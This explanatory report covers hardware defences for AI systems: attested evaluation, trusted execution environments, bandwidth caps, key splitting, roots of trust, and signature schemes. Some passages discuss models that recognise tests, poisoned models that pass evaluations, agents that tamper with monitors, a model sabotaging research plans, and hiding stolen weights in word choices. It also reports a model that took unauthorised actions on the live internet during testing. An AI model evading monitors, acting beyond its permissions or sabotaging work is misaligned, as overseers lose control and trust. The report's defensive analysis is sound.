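Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used such a GPU, an H100, together with Intel's TDX. Their system can attest training and fine-tuning as well as tests, and it added less than 11% to the time for common operations. Training programs often read their data from an unprotected disk in random order, which would give an ordinary running hash a different value each time. The system instead multiplies the hashes of the individual records, so the reading order doesn't affect the result, just as 3 × 5 × 7 and 7 × 3 × 5 both give 105.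 It hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so an attacker who swaps two records on the disk changes the result. The hashing can add much more time when the rest of the job is light. Collecting statistics on a large set of books took 577 minutes instead of 332.

Attested training can show that a model was trained on a particular dataset. This would expose a supplier who used different data. But if the approved dataset contained the poisoned examples about the bank, the proof would be valid and the model would still write insecure code.

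An attested score has a similar limit. As Chantasantitam and colleagues define it, the signed statement covers the model, its tokeniser (the part that splits text into tokens), the test data, the score and any GPU attestation. It doesn't cover prompts outside the test, so the poisoned model would get full marks on any test that didn't mention the bank. Even if a model passed all 500 questions in a test drawn at random from real requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, or 6,000 failures in a million requests. Real users also ask things that no test includes, and attackers deliberately look for them.

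A model might also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. For a random pair of one test transcript and one real one, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

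*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that a model's ability to recognise a test when asked can be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently when tested. Developers can look for warning signs, such as a model mentioning tests more often during safety evaluations than with real users. But as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes about its own use of this method, a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it.

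Attested tests are still useful because they prevent a simple and tempting fraud in which a company tests one model and sells another. They also let an auditor use secret questions. But an attested score predicts the model's behaviour no better than the same score from an honest company without special hardware.

### Who can watch a shielded model?

Hardware can't verify that a model behaves well, so somebody has to monitor what it does, and the hardware's protections can make that harder. Asad and Grunseid describe it as an advantage that a server's operator can run a model "without being able to read or alter it". This helps prevent an operator from stealing the model, but it also keeps the operator from noticing when the model is helping a customer write malware or when an agent has started following hidden instructions.

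Some companies promise not to read users' conversations with AI models. Tinfoil runs models in trusted execution environments, and its *Security and Privacy FAQ* states that it never captures readable prompts or answers, even to monitor abuse. Meta's Incognito Chat, the subject of *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), also keeps Meta from reading people's conversations with its AI. This privacy benefits users, but it rules out the usual method of catching misuse, in which the provider scans conversations on its own servers.

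A company can protect its weights and still monitor prompts. In the Anthropic design described earlier, for example, the company can scan prompts outside the protected loader. Monitoring conflicts with confidentiality when customers want their prompts hidden from the provider too.

One solution is to run the monitor inside a trusted execution environment and have the hardware attest to it too. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes that the monitoring party and the monitored party both sign a plan listing what to look for. An open-source model inside the environment then checks conversations against the plan, and any change to the plan needs new signatures from both parties. For example, a provider could look for attempts to build weapons without being able to search for political opinions. The checking model will make mistakes,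 as Llama Guard 3 did. It should also run at a higher privilege level than any agent it watches, or the agent may be able to tamper with it.

Such a monitor is also hard to build securely. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that undermined WhatsApp's privacy protections, all of which Meta has fixed. It warns that any input the hardware doesn't measure can become a vulnerability. An essay published by MIRI describes trusted execution environments as a possible way to restrict and monitor AI, but questions whether their security assumptions are acceptable. The doubt is strongest when the monitored party owns the server, because an owner has a motive to defeat the monitor and enough time to attach a device to the memory.

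### Six attacks compared

The table shows how far the hardware helps against six attacks on the company's server, assuming that the chips work as their makers intend.

| Attack | What the hardware does | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered boot loader | Prevents or reveals it | Verified boot stops the loader, and measured boot records a hash that the key service rejects. Both can fail if the firmware doing the checking has a flaw. |
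| Malicious administrator | Limits the damage | The administrator's software can't read the protected memory, but it may learn something from access patterns and can switch the server off. |
| Stolen disk | Prevents the thief from reading it | The disk holds only encrypted weights, and the key is in a TPM or a key service. |
| Hidden instructions | Misses them, but can limit the damage | The instructions arrive as ordinary text after the measurement. A protected policy can still block some actions, and a protected log can record them. |
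| Poisoned training | Usually misses it | The poisoned weights have the approved hash. Attested training can reveal a switch to different data, but not poison in the approved data. |
| Misaligned model | Misses the aims, but can limit the damage | The server is running exactly the model the company chose. The hardware can only keep certain keys and actions out of its reach. |

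## What can hardware still contain after the software is lost?

Suppose an intruder has full control of the operating system on the company's server and of all the software running on it, including the program that serves the model. The intruder can switch off that machine's filters, edit its logs and ignore its permissions. Only devices that the operating system can't reprogram still limit what the intruder can do.

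People use the word "containment" for three different results:

- **No theft.** The intruder never gets a usable copy of the weights.
- **No persistence.** The intruder loses control when the operator resets the machine.
- **No harm through permitted channels.** The intruder can't do damage with the connections the server needs for its work, such as the one that carries answers to customers.

A measure can achieve one of these goals without helping with the others. Cutting a server's power, for example, removes an intruder but doesn't bring back a file stolen the day before.

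### Keys that software can use but not copy

An intruder in the operating system can use a TPM's private key until the break-in ends, but can't copy it for use on another machine. If the key were an ordinary file, the company would have to assume the intruder had copied it, and replace it everywhere.

Removing an intruder doesn't undo what they did with the chip's key while they had access. If the chip signs firmware updates, the intruder needs only one signature on a malicious update, and that signature stays valid after the clean-up. If the chip decrypts the key to the weights, the intruder needs only one request, because the decrypted key then sits in memory they can read. Such chips therefore protect a machine's identity better than they protect the data that their keys unlock. It helps if the chip also limits how often it signs, or requires a person to press a button first.

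Hardware security keys are in wide use. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists them for staff logins, where they defeat fake login pages because they work only with the genuine website. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, proposes the same protection inside AI chips. Each chip that handles the most sensitive models would store its keys where the host computer can't read them.

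### Capping the data that leaves

Model weights are much larger than most secrets, so defenders can slow their theft by limiting the speed of the outgoing link. Sending one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days |
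| The same weights, stored with a quarter of the bits | 250 gigabytes | 3.3 minutes | 23 days |
| A small model | 4 gigabytes | 3.2 seconds | 8.9 hours |
| Source code for a training method | 10 megabytes | 0.008 seconds | 80 seconds |
| A decryption key | 256 bits | Under a millionth of a second | 0.0003 seconds |

A cap on a network link's speed has to be set in equipment that the intruder doesn't control. A limit in the server's operating system is useless once the intruder controls the server, and so is one in a network switch if the intruder has its administrator password. A link that physically can't exceed the cap is safest.

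Thiergart and colleagues build their design around such a cap. They put every system that handles the weights into a "Weight Enclave", a separate network inside one building, and use hardware to limit how much data can leave it. They say this limit would still hold if monitoring failed or an intruder got around the other defences. Anything too big for the link has to travel on encrypted drives. The cap could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which they list as an open question. They offer one speculative idea, which is to carry each day's training updates between sites by hand.

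There are four main objections to data caps, and the table already contains part of the answer to two of them.

A thief can shrink the weights before sending them by storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16, as developers often do to save memory, though this lowers the model's quality somewhat. It cuts the transfer time from 93 days to 23. Further compression damages the model more, so compression weakens the cap on outgoing data but doesn't defeat it.

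A thief can also use several links. If four data centres each hold a copy and have their own 1-megabit link, an intruder in all four can take a different quarter of the shrunken file from each, and the job takes under six days. The operator therefore has to set the limit for all copies together:

**cap per site = size of the weights in bits ÷ (time to hold out × shrinking factor × number of sites)**

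If an attacker can compress a one-terabyte model fourfold and copy it out through four sites at once, limiting each site's output to about 16,000 bits per second would make the theft take about a year. At four characters per token, that limit allows roughly 500 tokens per second, enough for ten conversations at 50 tokens per second each.

Legitimate traffic is the most serious problem. A service with a million simultaneous conversations at that speed has to send 1.6 gigabits per second, and an intruder who could use all of it for weights would need only 83 minutes to send the full terabyte. A checking device could block anything that doesn't look like ordinary text, but the intruder could then hide data in the choice of words. If each token hid one bit and the intruder's accomplices held 1% of the conversations, the full terabyte would take about 185 days, and the shrunken version 46.

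Caps on outgoing data suit a laboratory's internal research much better than a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company close to automating its own AI research, where the model is useful for internal work. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and they suggest ways to keep those outputs small, such as removing the model's written reasoning before an answer is sent out.

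No practical cap protects small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of the know-how behind AI systems can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. Weights are also exposed if the thief can reach a backup that holds an encrypted copy, because then only the 256-bit decryption key has to get past the cap (last row of the table). A company that relies on a cap therefore also has to keep that key out of the intruder's reach.

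### Links that work in one direction

A one-way link, or data diode, usually consists of an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so no software on it can send anything back. Because the receiver can't confirm that data arrived, as it would over an ordinary internet connection, the sender has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once.

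A one-way link into an isolated network lets a company load new software and training data while nothing leaves through that link. A one-way link out can carry a server's logs to a separate machine, where an intruder on the server can't erase what has already arrived. But an outward link can also carry model weights, so it also needs a cap on how much data it can send.

An inward link doesn't check what comes in, so poisoned training data passes through it as easily as good data. It also can't be the only link for a server that answers questions, because the answers have to get out. Power plants and military networks have used diodes for years, but diodes are less established in AI data centres. NIST's general advice on controlling data flows, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, includes one-way hardware as an option. In their own text, they call for a physically separate staging area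 where outside data waits until it has passed screening.

### Two people and a separate device

A company can require two employees to approve any copying of the weights. If a program on the compromised server enforces this rule, the intruder can bypass it. A stronger version uses cryptography so that neither employee has the whole key.

Suppose the key is 1011. A device picks a random number of the same length, say 0110, and gives it to one employee. The other employee gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011. Someone with only one share knows nothing about the key except its length, because every four-bit key is still equally likely.

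If the two key shares are combined in the server's memory, the intruder can copy the complete key. A separate device should combine them and do the decryption. The device also needs its own screen, because an intruder who controls an employee's computer can display a request for a routine backup while submitting a request to export the weights. Approval covers only the moment of access. Once a server is running the model, the weights are in its memory, and an intruder can read them there without anyone's approval.

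In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to grant temporary access to weights only after a prompt on a hardware authentication device, a written justification and another employee's approval. Its February 2026 report lists approval by a second employee as a control in use. Neither description shows whether the rule would still be enforced if the software that handles the requests were lost. Thiergart and colleagues also leave this open, since they accept either split keys or an approval workflow, which could be ordinary software.

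### Resetting the machine and cutting the power

A forced reset removes an intruder from a machine's firmware. A separate chip halts the main processor, replaces the start-up firmware with a protected copy and restarts the processor. The intruder must not be able to cancel this, so the chip can, for example, reset the server every day unless it receives a fresh, signed permission from another machine. The intruder can't forge the permission, and blocking it triggers the reset.

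If the restored software still has the flaw that let the intruder in, and breaking back in takes an hour, a daily reset leaves the intruder in control for 23 hours out of 24. The resets hardly slow a theft either, because the thief keeps whatever they have already downloaded. The 93-day download in the table would take 97 days. The intruder may also have left malware somewhere the reset doesn't touch, such as a disk, the management controller or a neighbouring server.

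Many current servers can restore their start-up firmware if a check at power-on fails. Resetting a healthy-looking server on a timer is much rarer, because it interrupts work and most operators prefer to reset only when they suspect a problem.

Cutting the power stops everything on a machine, including a download in progress, and the weights soon fade from the GPU's memory. But servers often get their power through strips that administrators control over the network, and these strips run their own firmware. If the intruder controls the strip, the operator may have to send someone to pull a plug or throw a breaker. Data centres have breakers mainly for fires and electrical accidents. Throwing one on suspicion alone takes an expensive service offline, and it achieves little if the intruder has already started a copy of the model elsewhere.

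### RAND's levels and the work towards the highest

How many of these measures a company needs depends on who is likely to try to steal its models. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defined the five security levels that most of the industry now uses. A system at SL1 should withstand amateurs. SL2 adds professionals looking for easy targets, SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 adds routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and SL5 adds those agencies' highest-priority operations.

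*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights, and hardware can block only some of them. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report it summarizes. Nevo and colleagues recommend physically protected trusted execution environments for both SL4 and SL5. Their hardware recommendations are most demanding at SL5, the highest level, where they add physical limits on bandwidth, completely isolated networks, and new hardware that would hold the weights and answer queries without ever releasing them, much as a TPM uses a key without releasing it.

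The draft by Thiergart and colleagues turns SL5 into detailed requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes engineers from leading AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Against that, the draft combines the capped enclaves with these hardware measures:

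- AI chips that accept only signed code and keep the host out of their memory, even if an intruder controls the host.
- Encryption on the links between chips, and two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between buildings, so that one supplier's mistake doesn't expose the traffic.
- Tamper protection wherever a chip holds unencrypted data, which may include erasing that data during an attack.
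- Shielded racks and rooms, because electronics leak faint radio signals that reveal what they are processing.

Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still rely on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code. No current chip prevents what they call composition attacks, in which a compromised host combines permitted operations into a forbidden one. For example, the host might ask the chip to copy a block of numbers and then send back a result. Both operations are permitted, but together they leak the model's weights if the block contains them. Ascend-CC, a research design, addresses this by having the chip's firmware check the order of operations. Another approach is to allow only large, pre-approved bundles of operations that someone has checked for leaks.

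New chip features take years to design, so 2028 looks optimistic for the parts that depend on chip makers. The buildings and the bandwidth caps need no new chips and could come sooner. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5.

### What Anthropic has in place

Anthropic has published more about its limits on outgoing data than most developers. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict data leaving the environments that hold its weights. If a transfer looks unusual, security systems can block it. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed, even if much of its network were compromised.

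The February 2026 report lists these controls first among ten and describes them as network-level restrictions that make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. That is a more modest aim than the hard cap in the SL5 draft, because it depends on someone noticing the theft. Anthropic gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing its models' weights would take.

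The same report excludes state attackers with novel methods and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post on ai.rud.is about the next edition, Anthropic says that no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet protect its weights from such attackers. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of its ten controls. It expects the problem to grow as it adds data centres and as theft becomes more attractive because other ways of copying its models are getting harder.

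Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its narrower aim. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that the corporate spies Anthropic promises to resist include any working at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies run Anthropic's models in their own data centres. The objection has some force, because a bandwidth limit in a cloud provider's network is a poor defence against the people who run that network. However, the post does not show that anyone at these companies has stolen a model.

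Anthropic has also been testing stricter isolation. Its *Previous goals* lists an early candidate project in which even its own researchers would use models only through an interface and never handle the raw weights. Anthropic chose instead to build a small mock-up of its work on isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much they slow people down, but these did not have matching physical security. It said it would move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future".

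### A guard processor beside every AI chip

All the measures so far serve the owner of the machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could also hold the owner to an agreement with others, such as a treaty limiting the computing power used to train a model. The proposed hardware, called flexHEG for short, has three main parts.

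The first part is a small "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can inspect the data and instructions going in and out, and encrypt what leaves. The second part is a sealed enclosure around both chips and their memory. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip. Nobody can trigger that circuit remotely, because otherwise an intruder could destroy a data centre with one command. The third part is an optional set of rules in the guarantee processor's firmware. The rules might, for example, let weights leave only in a form that certain other protected chips can decrypt.

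Such a rule would still apply after the host's operating system was lost, because the host can reach the chip only through the guarantee processor. Putting the memory inside the enclosure would also stop attackers from attaching devices to the memory connections, as they did in TEE.fail and similar attacks, as long as the enclosure held.

Signed firmware updates can change the rules. The chip's owner might control these updates alone, or several governments might have to sign them together. The guarantee processor could stop the AI chip if no update arrived for, say, three months. This would keep old flaws from lingering for years, as they do in ordinary servers. However, whoever signs the updates could shut down every chip by withholding them.

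FlexHEG is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues expect it to take several years and suggest starting with existing parts, such as a network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with seals and cameras in place of the special enclosure. They also suggest building on OpenTitan or Caliptra. MacDonald and colleagues' AI agents found dozens of flaws in those projects. This is concerning because a guarantee processor would have to do far more than either and withstand states that own the hardware.

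Petrie and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Rules could reach only the largest AI projects, because determined groups will always find some chips without the guard. A worldwide system for controlling computation could be abused, though they think requiring the consent of several rival states would make that harder. The guarantee processor has access only to the computation, so if a model is searching a program for security flaws, the hardware can't distinguish a user who means to repair them from one who means to exploit them.

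### Harm through permitted channels

A data cap has the same limitation. A malicious email of 2,000 characters crosses a 1-megabit-per-second link in 16 milliseconds, and a model that serves customers must be able to send messages of that size.

Incidents from 2026 show where physical barriers would help. Physically disconnecting the models from the internet would have stopped the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so hardware could have prevented the harm only by removing a connection that the test called for. Anthropic has since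 done roughly that. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it now requires outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use hardened sandboxes without internet access.

An isolated model can still do harm through the work it produces. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a powerful model inside an enclave could save bandwidth by sending out short research plans for weaker models to carry out. The powerful model could sabotage a plan without making it longer. In their draft, they treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider and expect defences against states to cover much of the threat, but they leave measures aimed specifically at such models to later versions.

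Hardware can limit some of this harm without judging what a message means. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills, and a separate device holds the key that signs the bank payments. The device signs at most 20 payments a day, none above $1,000, and only a person standing next to it can change those limits. An intruder who controls the agent and its server can still steal at most $20,000 a day until somebody checks the account.

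## What makes a root of trust worth relying on?

A hardware root of trust, such as a payment device, only limits an intruder who can't reprogram it. The surest way to prevent reprogramming is to build its rules permanently into the chip, but then nobody can correct a mistake in them, as with the Boot ROM flaw behind the checkm8 exploit. If the manufacturer can update the rules, so can an attacker who steals the update key or finds a flaw in the update code.

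### A small part that never changes

Designers handle this by splitting the root of trust, as Caliptra does between its read-only code and its updatable firmware. The read-only code starts the first part of the firmware, a small program that CHIPS Alliance calls the First Mutable Code. That program starts the larger runtime firmware, which handles requests from the rest of the machine. An operator can replace the runtime firmware on a running server, but replacing the First Mutable Code requires a full restart.

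CHIPS Alliance keeps Caliptra's scope minimal and leaves advanced uses out of the specification, partly so that more companies will adopt it. But even the smallest read-only program has to include a method of checking signatures, and that method can't be changed during the chip's lifetime.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is a complete small computer. lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, runs the project with Google and other partners. The first production design has a simple processor called Ibex, 32 KB of read-only memory, a random number generator, encryption circuits and a key manager that derives keys without exposing them to software. A manufacturer can make OpenTitan as a separate chip or build it into a larger one.

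Caliptra is a root of trust that is always built into another chip, such as a processor, a GPU or a disk controller. With a separate TPM, an attacker can tap the wires between the TPM and the processor it protects, but Caliptra has no such wires. Each chipmaker still has to connect Caliptra to its own design, and a review of Caliptra doesn't cover that work.

Both projects publish their circuit designs as well as their firmware. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone can contribute or attend meetings, but the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. If each has one vote, AMD and NVIDIA, which sell data-centre chips, can't pass a change if Google and Microsoft, which buy such chips, both oppose it.

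Secret designs have a poor record even when experts examine them. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab extracted signing keys from Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had been in Infineon's cryptographic code for 14 years, during which the chips passed about 80 high-level security evaluations. But publishing code only helps if competent people examine it. EDK II's network-boot flaw went unnoticed for 18 years even though the code was public.

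Microsoft paid the security company NCC Group to review version 0.9 of Caliptra in 2023, before the first full release. In 2026, AI agents and the developers found dozens of flaws in Caliptra's code. Much of that code was newer than the review, which shows how quickly an audit goes out of date. The findings also give a buyer more evidence for judging Caliptra than they would have for a closed product with no published flaws.

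Adoption of Caliptra is growing, though the public evidence comes mostly from the companies involved. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) names three companies that had built version 1 into products: AMD, Axiado and ASPEED, which makes management controller chips. Microsoft has since reported broad adoption. In *Caliptra*, written around the project's launch in 2022, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require the design in every processor, network chip and storage controller they buy. Such a requirement would do more for adoption than the design's merits, because few suppliers can afford to lose both customers.

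### What a mathematical proof covers

Engineers usually test a chip design by simulating it on many inputs, but they can't try every possible one. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that the design meets its specification for every input.

Proofs now cover substantial parts of this hardware. In 2025, researchers at Oxford and elsewhere proved that a security-enhanced variant of the Ibex processor carries out its instructions as a formal specification defines them. In 2024, Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT went further with a much smaller product, a signing device built around Ibex. They proved that it computes correct signatures and leaks nothing about its key through the timing of its signals. The Caliptra project also publishes formal checks for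 several of its cryptographic circuits.

The proofs do not cover anything the specification omits. If Caliptra's start-up specification did not require comparing the firmware's version number with the counter in the fuses, a proof that the read-only code follows the specification would still succeed, but firmware with known flaws would start. The MIT proof also does not cover power use or an attacker who makes the circuit malfunction, and no proof about a design shows that the factory made that design.

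AI has made proofs easier to write. A Claude model wrote the proofs in Anthropic's lattice papers, discussed below, and the proof checker Lean accepted them. Nobody has to trust the model, because Lean is an ordinary program that checks every step. It is less clear how far such work has reached roots of trust. Chip designers mostly use proof tools other than Lean, and up to 2025 much of the research on language models in this field had the models write the properties to be proved. Handing over that step is risky, because a checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong property.

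### Induced faults and leaks

If a chip stores the result of a signature check as one bit, an attacker who disturbs the power supply at the right moment may change a rejection into an acceptance or make the processor skip the check. In 2021 Robert Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used this kind of attack on the security processor in three generations of AMD's server chips. A brief drop in voltage made the processor accept their public key instead of AMD's, and it then ran their firmware.

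OpenTitan's software stores "true" as 11100111001 and "false" as 00111010100. The two patterns differ in eight places, so flipping a single bit gives a value that is neither, and the software treats that as an attack. The chip also has a second copy of its processor that runs the same instructions a few clock cycles later, and a separate circuit raises an alarm if the results differ.

Such defences are easy to lose during design. The software that turns a design into a circuit removes duplicate parts to save space, and these can include copies added for safety. In 2022 Pascal Nasahl and colleagues used a formal tool to examine finished OpenTitan circuits. They found serious weaknesses to induced faults in the encryption block and contributed the repairs.

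An attacker who measures a chip's power use while it checks a boot signature learns nothing secret, because the check uses only a public key. Signing an attestation uses the chip's private key, so the same measurements could reveal it. Designers protect that key by masking, which splits each secret number into random shares that the circuit processes separately.

Masking is hard to do completely. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) describes the circuit that performs Caliptra's newer signatures. In 2025, two other researchers recovered a signing key from an earlier version of the circuit using about 10,000 power measurements. CHIPS Alliance lists side-channel countermeasures in Adams Bridge 2.0, the version used in Caliptra 2.1.

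### What happens at the factory

A published design doesn't help much if the factory builds something else. Most chip companies send their designs to an outside manufacturer, and a small addition made there could, for example, switch off a signature check when a rare signal arrives. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it because they would never send that signal.

The most direct check is to take a few chips apart and compare microscope images with the design. Endres Puschner and colleagues tried this on four chips with 40 small differences from their designs, and found 37. The three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres, and the newest AI chips have much smaller features. The method also destroys the chips it examines, so it is better at catching a factory that alters every chip than one that alters a few for a particular customer.

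Secrets can leak at the factory too. Each Caliptra chip needs a unique secret in its fuses, and anyone who copied that secret during production could later impersonate the chip. After delivery, the owner can burn 256 random bits into a second set of fuses. CHIPS Alliance lists both as inputs to the chip's derived keys, so a thief with only the factory's secret would still have to guess the owner's 256 bits.

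### Signature schemes fixed in silicon

An attacker who can calculate a vendor's private key from its public key can sign firmware for every chip that accepts that key, without tampering with a factory or stealing anything. The public key comes with the firmware, so the attacker can do the calculation at home. In the second half of 2026, AI changed the outlook for several of the signature schemes that chips use.

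RSA, a scheme from the 1970s, is secure only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes a record set in September, when a team at the company Cognition used an AI coding system to factor a 260-digit number. The work took about three weeks and $400,000 of computing. The AI improved the engineering but did not change the mathematical method. From this result, the paper estimates that breaking a 1024-bit RSA key would cost about $30 million, and that a 2048-bit key is roughly a hundred billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

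Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents then worked with cryptographers to find even cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys. Forging signatures without factoring the key was already possible in a narrow case. Schneier (2026) describes a new implementation of a 2007 method that works only on signatures without padding, the fixed formatting that real systems normally add.

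Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that one forgery by DeepMind's method takes four billion queries. Such queries normally go to the device that holds the signing key. A device that signed once a second would need 127 years to answer them, so the attack poses little risk to a vendor that signs a few firmware files a day. Factoring is a greater danger for boot signatures because it requires no queries. A state might well pay $30 million for a key that unlocks a whole product line, and any chip that still relies on 1024-bit RSA needs replacing. Secure Boot mostly uses 2048-bit keys, which Kovacs reports are still secure.

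ML-DSA, the main signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm has an advantage only when a size called the degree becomes extremely large. ML-DSA keeps the degree at 256 and gets stronger by adding more components.

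In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible, so boot signatures that use ML-DSA are as safe in practice as they were in October. The panel expects the new attack to improve and therefore recommends the highest security level each system can support.

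AI has already done more damage to a less established scheme. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, halved the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. Halving a 128-bit key, for example, cuts an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. No boot chip should depend on HAWK yet, but the result is a reason not to make any new scheme the only one fixed in silicon.

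On 2 December the NSA, which breaks codes for the US government and protects its secrets, issued a joint statement with two other federal offices. It said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat. It did not name the affected schemes. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that many people confuse these unpublished discoveries with Anthropic's published work on lattices.

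Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the discoveries weaken 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures, such as those using P-256. These signatures are popular in chips because they are short and fast. The NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but it allows 3072-bit RSA, and even 2048-bit RSA for old equipment.

The guidance could have an innocent explanation. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that it doesn't call the listed schemes broken and that none of them had approval for national security systems anyway. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds this hard to reconcile with the tolerance for 2048-bit RSA, which also lacks approval and which experts had rated weaker than P-256. He adds that Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting the more powerful kinds of P-256 certificate while continuing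 to accept 2048-bit RSA. Valsorda's inference is probably right, but nobody outside a small group knows whether breaking a P-256 key costs thousands of dollars or billions.

A weakness in P-256 would affect OpenTitan much more than Caliptra. OpenTitan's read-only code checks a P-256 signature, though the manufacturer can also make it check one of the hash-based signatures described below. Caliptra uses P-384, which Valsorda considers acceptable only for a while.

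NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to adopt them faster. Soghoian adds that NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older schemes but did not mention the private disclosures. For a chip designer, the statement supports using ML-DSA but leaves open how long P-384 will last.

### Signatures made from hashes

A root of trust already relies on a hash function for its measurements. Hash-based signatures add no other mathematical assumption, so neither factoring nor lattice attacks affect them.

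The simplest version can sign only one file. The vendor generates 256 pairs of random secrets and publishes the hash of each secret. To sign a file, the vendor computes the file's 256-bit hash and reveals one secret from each pair, the left one for a 0 and the right one for a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and check the results against the published list. A different file has a different hash, so a forger would need secrets that the vendor hasn't revealed.

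Each further signature made with the same pairs reveals more of their secrets. After five signatures, only about 16 of the 256 pairs still have a hidden secret, and a forger can find a usable file in about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts. A scheme called LMS therefore combines many one-time keys under one short public key. With 15 levels, it allows 32,768 signatures, enough for ten a day for about nine years. But the signing machine has to keep a record of which keys it has used, and restoring it from an old backup could make it reuse some. SLH-DSA avoids this problem by choosing from an extremely large set of keys, but its signatures are longer.

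| Scheme | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 64 | 64 | Elliptic curves |
| P-384 | 96 | 96 | Elliptic curves |
| RSA, 3072 bits | 384 | 384 | Factoring |
| LMS, 15 levels, short hashes | 48 | 1,620 | Hashes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signatures | 32 | 7,856 | Hashes |
| ML-DSA, highest level | 2,592 | 4,627 | Lattices |

Even the longest signature here is tiny compared with a firmware file of several hundred kilobytes, so size is no reason to avoid hash-based signatures at start-up. ML-DSA is better suited to attestation, where the chip itself has to sign often and quickly. Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announced in March that the latest TPM specification supports ML-DSA for attestation keys.

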